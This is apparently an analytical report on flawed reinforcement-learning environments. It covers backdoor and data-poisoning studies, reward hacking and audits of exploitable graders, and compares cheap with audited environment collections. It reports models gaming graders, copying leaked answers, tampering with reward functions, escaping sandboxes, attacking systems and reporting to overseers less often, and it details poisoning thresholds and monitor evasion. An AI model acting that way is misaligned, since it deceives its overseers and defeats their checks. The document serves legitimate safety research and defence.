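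Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have hidden an effect of dilution. To check, Souly and colleagues kept model size fixed and trained each of the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The backdoor still emerged after a similar number of poisoned documents each time.

They found nearly the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. According to a formula they fitted to the results, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a data set of 1,000 and about 34 in a data set of 100,000, so a hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed by only about four. Other formulas could fit the same results, so these figures are approximate.

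The number of updates on poisoned data may matter more than the number of poisoned documents. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the switch. They suspect that it needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If GRPO behaves similarly, a model would learn less from 16 uses of an exploit in one group than from 16 uses spread over 16 steps.

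### Clean data that removes a backdoor

Unrelated clean data removed a backdoor when it came after the poisoned data instead of alongside it. Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and then continued with harmless instructions. After about 100,000 of these, the trigger almost never worked. A model can gradually lose a behaviour that training no longer reinforces, so the argument that clean data has no effect on a learned exploit is too strong.

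Examples that directly opposed the behaviour weakened it much faster. GPT-3.5-turbo had learned to answer in German after a trigger, and Souly and colleagues then trained it to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The Llama experiment used a different model and behaviour, so the results are not exactly comparable. But the gap between 100 and 100,000 examples suggests that a developer would gain more from a few tasks in which the exploit visibly fails than from many tasks that don't contain the exploit.

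Flawed environments that nobody has noticed usually stay in the mixture, so the model can keep earning reward from them while also training on the clean ones. This is closer to the experiments that mixed clean and poisoned data throughout training, where extra clean data hardly helped. If a developer removes a flawed environment early in training, the exploit may fade.

### Why the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning

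Souly and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, so applying their result to exploitable environments is a conjecture. Every poisoned document demonstrates the unwanted behaviour, whereas a model learns nothing from an environment's flaw unless it finds the exploit. Once it does, each rewarded use makes the next more likely. In an environment with 10,000 rollouts, the model would use the exploit nine times at a rate of 0.09% but 9,000 times at a rate of 90%, so no fixed number of flawed environments corresponds to 250 poisoned documents.

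The trigger was also a phrase that clean text practically never contains, so clean text could not teach the model a different response to it. Flawed environments often look like clean ones, so the model has more opportunity to learn a different response from the clean ones. However, a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger, while a model that has learned to exploit graders may do so wherever it finds an opportunity.

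The behaviour, writing gibberish after a phrase, was also narrow and easy to learn and measure. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier studies found harder to implant.

A later study, *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), poisoned reinforcement learning itself. It added 200 poisoned tasks to training sets of about 8,000 to 13,000 ordinary tasks in mathematics, science or programming, so that a trigger would make the model answer harmful requests. The attack worked about equally well with different amounts of clean data. In the mathematics experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers in 67.1% of tests with the trigger when it trained on the poisoned and ordinary tasks together, and in 66.5% when it trained on the poisoned tasks alone.

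The model trained for five passes through the data with eight rollouts per task, so it made about 8,000 rollouts on the poisoned tasks either way. Adding clean tasks lengthened the run without reducing the number of poisoned rollouts, as in the third row of the table above. This is the closest evidence that the number can matter more than the share in reinforcement learning. But Guo and colleagues had selected the poisoned tasks for their effect and added a trigger that the clean tasks lacked, and neither is true of tasks whose grader has an accidental gap.

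### Mixtures in which the share seemed to matter

Studies of emergent misalignment suggest that the share matters more. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned a model on mixtures of correct and deliberately incorrect answers. The model became broadly misaligned only when the share of incorrect answers passed a threshold, which was somewhere between 25% and 75% depending on the subject. The correct answers responded to the same kinds of question as the incorrect ones, so each showed the model what to do instead of giving bad advice.

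Khalifa and colleagues explicitly contrast their results with the 250 documents. In their test with 2,000 example solutions to the arithmetic puzzle, when 5% of the examples were hacks, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B eventually hacked in about 40% of rollouts and Qwen2.5-3B in about half as many. When 10% or 20% were hacks, both models reached roughly 45% to 52%. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of hacks caused the difference.

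Their design cannot separate the effect of the number from that of the share, because the total was fixed at 2,000. Shares of 5%, 10% and 20% therefore meant 100, 200 and 400 hacks. They suggest that their models needed a higher concentration because they were much smaller than those of Souly and colleagues. But the models in this test had about 3 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues' result held for models as small as 600 million.

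Llama-3.2-3B hacked far more after imitating 100 hacks that made up 5% of a collection of examples than after imitating about 187 that made up 1.2% of a larger collection. This would be expected if the honest examples weakened the effect of the hacks. But the larger collection also gave the model much more practice at the puzzle, so the difference in share may not be the only cause.

The share also matters for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a share ε of the training tokens was corrupted. They then measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and found that it roughly followed a power law:

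*Δ ≈ C × εᵃ*

C and *a* are constants fitted to the results, and both changed with model size and training length.

There is a simple argument that *a* should be 2. A small amount of corruption shifts the model's parameters in proportion to ε. The clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so a small shift raises the loss in proportion to ε². Diluting the corrupted data tenfold would then reduce the damage a hundredfold.

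Halder and colleagues observed exponents that were not whole numbers, and they prove that this smooth picture cannot produce such exponents. They propose that rare but informative examples cause them, because a learner that limits the influence of extreme examples to protect itself from corruption also learns less from the rare ones. In their simplified model, the exponent is *q* ÷ (*q* + 2) when data is limited and 2 − 2 ÷ *q* when it is plentiful, where a lower *q* means that extreme examples are more common. If *q* is 3, diluting the corruption tenfold reduces the damage about fourfold when data is limited and about 21-fold when it is plentiful.

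Dilution works here because clean text directly teaches the predictions that the corrupted text disturbs. It should also help preserve accuracy in reinforcement learning, since every well-graded programming task teaches some programming. It is less clear that dilution would counter a tendency to cheat.

### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied the share of exploitable environments in a reinforcement learning run while holding their number and the rollouts on each constant. Ward and colleagues included a version of the arithmetic puzzle in which only half the prompts allowed hacks, but they used it to compare remedies. Khalifa and colleagues varied the examples that models imitated before reinforcement learning, and Guo and colleagues varied the clean data used alongside a deliberate attack.

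A direct test could train a model on 20 flawed environments alone, on those 20 plus 180 clean ones, and on those 20 plus 1,980 clean ones, with the same number of rollouts for each flawed environment in every run. The flawed share would fall from 100% to 10% to 1% while the number of flawed environments stayed the same. A fourth run with 200 flawed environments out of 2,000 would have the same 10% share as the second run, but ten times as many flawed environments.

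Each run would need two versions, one in which the clean environments let the model try the exploit and fail, and one in which they give it no chance to try. If extra clean environments reduced hacking only in the first version, developers would have reason to add tasks in which known exploits fail, rather than just more tasks.

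## Many cheap environments or fewer audited ones

Nobody appears to have spent the same budget on a large, cheap collection of environments and on a small, audited one, then compared the models trained on each. Developers therefore have to estimate how much the flaws harm training and how much the extra variety helps. Audits in 2026 found faults in a large share of environments. Many of these faults became apparent only once a model was training, so developers still need to check environments during training, even after careful work beforehand.

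### The case for volume

Several people Barber and Denain interviewed put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and an especially complex programming task can cost $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack costs around $300,000, though one copy can support many tasks.

Reinforcement learning needs far more examples than a person does. In a podcast, staff at Erdil's company, Mechanize, say that laboratories therefore buy cheaper training environments in very large numbers, but spend more per task on evaluations because human researchers have little time and need clean results. Erdil adds that a training run usually uses each task only a couple of times.

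A collection also needs tasks of the right difficulty throughout the run. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time, because some of the tasks it never solves become learnable later. The developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A small collection could therefore run out of useful tasks well before training ends.

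The experiments on random grading errors support buying many cheap environments, because more tasks could plausibly make up for a small loss of accuracy. But cheap environments are often generated automatically, which tends to repeat the same errors across tasks. If a program generates 1,000 tasks from one template, a gap in the template's grader lets one exploit work on all of them. Erdil and colleagues also expect automatic generation to reduce variety, so the number of tasks can overstate how much a model will learn from them.

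### The case for quality

Erdil and colleagues argue that cheap tasks waste the computation spent on them. They start from the price of xAI's Grok 4 model in August 2025, $15 per million output tokens, and treat it as what the same computation could have earned elsewhere. They expected rollouts on difficult tasks to reach 500,000 tokens within a year, and assumed groups of 64 rollouts and five uses of each task across research and production runs:

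*500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 rollouts × 5 uses = $2,400 per task*

With the 100,000-token rollouts they considered typical at the time, the same calculation gives $480. They concluded that a laboratory spending $2,400 to train on a task should not pay only $100 for the task itself, and they predicted prices of a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a range mostly below that.

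The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Erdil and colleagues attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run used 16 rollouts per question, which would cut the $2,400 to $600. The price of Grok 4 presumably also includes a profit margin. Even if computation is expensive, whether a developer should spend a similar amount on the task depends on how much the extra money improves the task, which Erdil and colleagues do not estimate. Their company also sells the kind of environment they recommend.

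Others claim that poor environments have held back reinforcement learning so far, and that good ones would quickly raise performance. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a sceptical forum post, describes this as a common reply to forecasts of slower progress. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many sellers have language models write copies of websites, and that these copies are buggy and useless.

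Broken tasks of every kind waste computation, and exploitable ones also carry the risk that cheating will spread. The most direct evidence on this risk from a developer's own environments comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments that either a model had hacked during an earlier training run or reviewers had found hackable.

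Anthropic then put the model in simulated situations, some based on the summer's security incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox (the isolated computer system it was supposed to stay in), attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward function and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. In the cybersecurity simulations, it behaved worse than the same model before this training and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

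This result is stronger than most from the open-model experiments, and it suggests that exploits in real training environments can do serious damage. However, Anthropic trained the model only on hackable environments, so the experiment does not show what 80 of them would do among thousands of sound ones. The results of the model's actions were also simulated by another language model. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its quality control works.

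### What the Avalon-M1 audit found

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed public account of auditing during a training run. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams, with a lead agent and up to eight specialists. The company used 147 environments, a figure few developers publish. These contained 2,201,439 tasks, and the model trained on 30,509 of them, or 1.4%. The company built most of the environments itself and took the rest from public releases.

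Zarov and colleagues audited the environments before training and then every one to three days during it. Each round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. For every session, they extracted the results of the model's actions, the rewards, the errors and the reason the session ended. They then looked for four kinds of warning sign:

- **Impossible events**, such as a session with two final results.
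- **Crashes**, measured by how many sessions each environment lost.
- **Suspicious actions**, such as reading the grader's files, looking up later versions of the code or downloading from code-hosting sites.
- **Suspicious scores**, especially many sessions with exactly the same score. They also reconstructed what the model had built in the three best sessions of each environment and checked what it did.

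They confirmed every finding in the original logs before changing anything, then made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. If each repository held one environment, 78% of the collection needed at least one fix. Many fixes dealt with crashes or broken tasks, so 78% is not the share that a model could exploit. The table gives the main kinds of fault, and one environment can appear in several rows.

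| Fault | Example | Environments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback reveals the answer or the hidden tests | Failed submissions returned the name and result of every hidden test | 60 |
| The model can find the solution | The finished code was still in the project's main branch in 519 of 2,698 tasks | 14 |
| An existing program does the work | A database server supposedly written in Rust started one written in Python | 15 |
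| The program contains a table of answers | A C compiler recognised the test programs and printed stored outputs | 2 |
| The same answer every time earns a high score | A program that always printed "error" earned 75% of the best honest score | 16 |
| The reward favours the wrong behaviour | The reward grew with the number of actions | 11 |
| Grading is wrong or the task is broken | The reference answer was wrong | 34 |
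| Sessions crash | The session ran out of memory | 49 |

Leaked references alone affected 60 environments, about 41% of the collection. A leak does not always lead to cheating, and removing it can be simple. Zarov and colleagues limited the feedback to whether the work was correct, its score and the relevant counts.

Other faults came back in a new form. In several sets of bug-fixing tasks, the model could find the official repair in the project's version history. After the auditors removed it from one of these sets, OpenSWE, the model downloaded the code or the repair from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. The average reward was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the others. Blocking the internet entirely would have broken tasks that need to install software, so Zarov and colleagues wrote rules for individual sites, paths and types of request.

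The table of answers was even harder to remove. The task was to write a C compiler, and the model could run the public test programs through an existing compiler to get the correct outputs. The auditors already changed the names and spacing in those programs before grading, to catch stored answers. One agent ignored names and spacing when it looked up a program, so its table still matched all 518 altered programs. That agent scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. More thorough alterations made the table fail on 98.6% of programs, but the only complete fix is to generate new test programs for each grading.

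Zarov and colleagues discovered many kinds of fault in the model's rollouts rather than by reading code, and they conclude that training a model in an environment is the most thorough way to audit it. An environment can therefore pass a careful inspection and still be exploitable. The result also explains why fixing one exploit at a time can take a lot of work. A check for all prohibited outside help takes more work to build than a check for one command, but it leaves the model fewer workarounds.

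The audit also found errors that made honest work look worse. If a crash returns a score of zero, training treats it as a failed attempt. Crashes tend to follow particular behaviour, such as using a lot of memory, so the zero scores discourage that behaviour even when it is useful. In 23 environments, Zarov and colleagues also had to fix stricter checks that blocked honest programs or hid their results.

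The paper reports no comparison run on the unrepaired environments, so it cannot show how much the fixes improved the model's skill or honesty. In safety tests, the trained model almost always refused to take harmful actions, but in two of three scenarios it reported problems to human overseers less often than before training. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because nothing in training rewarded such reports. If so, repairing graders would not have prevented the decline.

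### Hardening the environment without losing honest work

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) made a controlled comparison of ordinary and hardened environments, testing 13 finished models on data processing, log analysis, program optimisation and file reconstruction. In the ordinary version, the grader's files sat near the files the model had to use, as they do in many public benchmarks. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. It found a file with the answers in a neighbouring folder and copied them.

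The hardened version restricted access to files, protected the grader, checked each step and randomised intermediate results. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate went from 83.2% to 82.8%, which was not a statistically significant change. Protecting the grader and strictly checking outputs reduced exploits by 41.5% on their own, and restricting file access reduced them by 36.9%. With the answer folder removed, o3 solved the log task without an exploit.

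These measures take less work than writing new tasks, because a developer can apply the same file restrictions to many environments. But even a low exploit rate matters in training. If a model used exploits at the rates Thaman measured, about 66% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain at least one exploit in the ordinary environments, and about 12% would in the hardened ones. Hardening would therefore reduce the chances for exploits to spread but not eliminate them.

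Thaman did not train any models, so the experiment cannot show whether a model would have learned to get around the new protections. In a separate test, Thaman made the tasks harder without changing the available exploits, and every model's exploit rate rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.8%, and o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%. A developer who uses easy tasks to check an environment may therefore underestimate cheating on the harder tasks that training is meant to teach. Thaman also expects hardening to become less effective as models find subtler exploits.

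### How to spend $1 million

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer has $1 million for environments and enough computation for 1 million rollouts, which it spreads evenly across the environments it buys. It can buy 2,000 cheap environments at $500 each, of which 20% are flawed, or 400 audited ones at $2,500 each, of which 2% are flawed.

| | Cheap environments | Audited environments |
|---|---|---|
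| Total | 2,000 | 400 |
| Flawed | 400 (20%) | 8 (2%) |
| Rollouts per environment | 500 | 2,500 |
| Rollouts in flawed environments | 200,000 | 20,000 |

Auditing reduces harm tenfold if harm is proportional to the share of flawed environments, and fiftyfold if it is proportional to their number. The audited collection is better either way, so in this case the developer doesn't have to determine whether share or number matters more.

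The comparison is less clear if the harm comes from the first exploit that the model finds. This assumes that one success is enough to start the exploit spreading, which is a pessimistic assumption. The chance of at least one success then depends on how rarely the model finds an exploit in a flawed environment:

| Chance of an exploit in each flawed rollout | Found in the cheap collection | Found in the audited collection |
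|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1 million | 18% | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 86% | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Almost certain | 86% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain |

Auditing helps a great deal if exploits are very rare, but hardly at all if the model finds one in every 1,000 attempts. In practice, an audit would probably remove the obvious exploits first and leave those that are harder to find, which would improve the odds further. The developer needs to catch easy-to-find exploits during training.

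At Erdil and colleagues' estimate of $7.50 per rollout, the developer would spend $1.5 million on rollouts in flawed environments with the cheap collection and $150,000 with the audited one. The difference is more than the whole budget for environments. Not all the money spent on these rollouts is wasted, since many of them may not exploit the flaw.

The audited collection's main disadvantage is its size. If each environment contains one task and the developer uses groups of 64 rollouts, it would have to repeat each audited task about 39 times to use all its computation. With two uses per task, the audited collection would support 51,200 rollouts and the cheap one 256,000, so the developer would have to leave computation unused, repeat tasks more often or buy more environments.

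The lost variety matters more when the model has to learn a wider range of work. If there were 1,000 kinds of work and each environment covered one at random, the 1,600 sound environments in the cheap collection would cover about 80% of them, and the 392 sound ones in the audited collection about 32%. With only 100 kinds of work, the audited collection would cover 98%, and buying more environments would add very little. A developer training a model for one kind of programming therefore has a stronger case for a small, audited collection than a developer training a general office assistant.

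This calculation favours the cheap collection by assuming that cheap environments are as varied as expensive ones. It also assumes one grader per task. When thousands of tasks share a grader, a developer can audit it once for all of them. Avalon-M1's 147 environments contained more than 2 million tasks, so paying for quality did not always mean having fewer tasks. Individual tasks can still have their own faults, like the coding tasks that had the solution in the main branch.

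### Combining screening, audits and monitoring

A developer can also check every environment cheaply and reserve expensive audits for those that matter most. Suppose it spends the $1 million as follows:

1. It buys 1,400 cheap environments for $700,000.
2. It screens all of them for $50 each, or $70,000. The screen identifies half of the 280 flawed environments, and the developer discards those.
3. It spends the remaining $230,000 on thorough audits of the 115 environments it plans to use most, at $2,000 each. This lowers their flawed share to 2%.

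If those 115 environments then receive half of all rollouts, the three policies compare like this:

| Policy | Environments | Flawed | Rollouts in flawed environments | Kinds of work covered, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cheap | 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 80% |
| All audited | 400 | 8 | 2% | 32% |
| Mixed | 1,260 | About 130 | About 7% | 68% |

The mixed policy keeps most of the variety and removes about two-thirds of the exposure to flaws. It still leaves about 130 flawed environments, which could matter if they all shared an easily found exploit. The result also depends on the screen's success rate, which is invented.

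Some screening costs very little. Zarov and colleagues recommend submitting empty, constant and random answers to every grader and checking that they score about zero. In one of their environments, a simulated program that guessed at random would have scored eight times as much as an incomplete but honest reference program. Rajan's comparison of patches with their references cost about five cents per patch, so a developer could also check a large collection for incorrect work that was rewarded.

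People still have to decide what to do with the flags, and this can become the limiting factor. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees called quality control the main obstacle to producing more environments. One founder said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work.

It is also hard to predict which environments will receive the most rollouts. Avalon-M1's training software sampled an environment more often when the model's reward there was changing quickly. This directs computation towards tasks from which the model is learning, but a spreading exploit also makes the reward rise quickly. The software could therefore send more rollouts to a flawed environment just as the model is learning to exploit it. Zarov and colleagues do not report whether this happened, but a sudden rise in sampling would be a good reason to audit an environment again.

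Monitoring rollouts during training can find exploits that earlier checks missed. Penalising the rollouts that the monitor flags can shift cheating to exploits it does not detect, as the experiments with incomplete detectors showed. It is safer to use the flags to find and repair the flawed environment, and to grade rollouts occasionally with a correct verifier to check whether true reward is still rising.

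### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's account shows what can happen when a company adds environments faster than it can check them. In February, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also exploited a reward for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers. Anthropic returned to an earlier copy of the model and changed the environments before resuming training.

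By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs, which might teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors.

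The 10% is a rare published figure from a leading laboratory, but it is hard to compare with other audits because Anthropic does not say how many environments it had or how many of the flagged ones were exploitable. Its process also missed some flaws, and human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings from automated monitors. Even with a good detector, a developer can train on flawed environments if reviewers are under pressure or the rules for dismissing a warning are too loose.

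Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer, after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The pause was mainly about containment. The company built a classifier that flags possible attempts to escape the training environment, and adapted it so that training would not reward the model for evading it. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier.

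OpenAI also paused training in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It temporarily held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). It kept many other workloads for its Astra model paused until it could move them to more secure systems. According to Fortune (2026), both companies named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts safety staff within 30 minutes and automatically pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

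These security measures limit what a model can do when it tries to cheat, but they do not make the grader more accurate. A model could still learn to exploit unit tests inside a perfectly sealed system. Developers need both secure environments and accurate graders, and a company that announces it has paused or secured its environments has not necessarily fixed its graders.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a detailed, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and OpenAI describes equally rigorous ones for AI as a long-term aim.

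*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend that AI agents and people review training data and that developers adjust graders to penalise attempts to hack them. According to Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a Chinese news report, the agents should also find and repair flawed environments. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case would have to write a report looking for weaknesses in it, and each of the senior leaders who review it could veto the training run.

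OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The company also says developers should train frontier models without live internet access. This would remove one of the ways Avalon-M1's agents found solutions, but it would make some realistic tasks harder to build.

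Both companies accepted delays to improve their checks, which suggests that they considered some flaws too serious to leave. But these are the companies' own accounts, and neither company reports the size of its collection, its spending per environment or the share of rollouts that used an exploit. Outsiders cannot tell, then, whether the companies now buy fewer, better environments or check more of a collection that is still growing.
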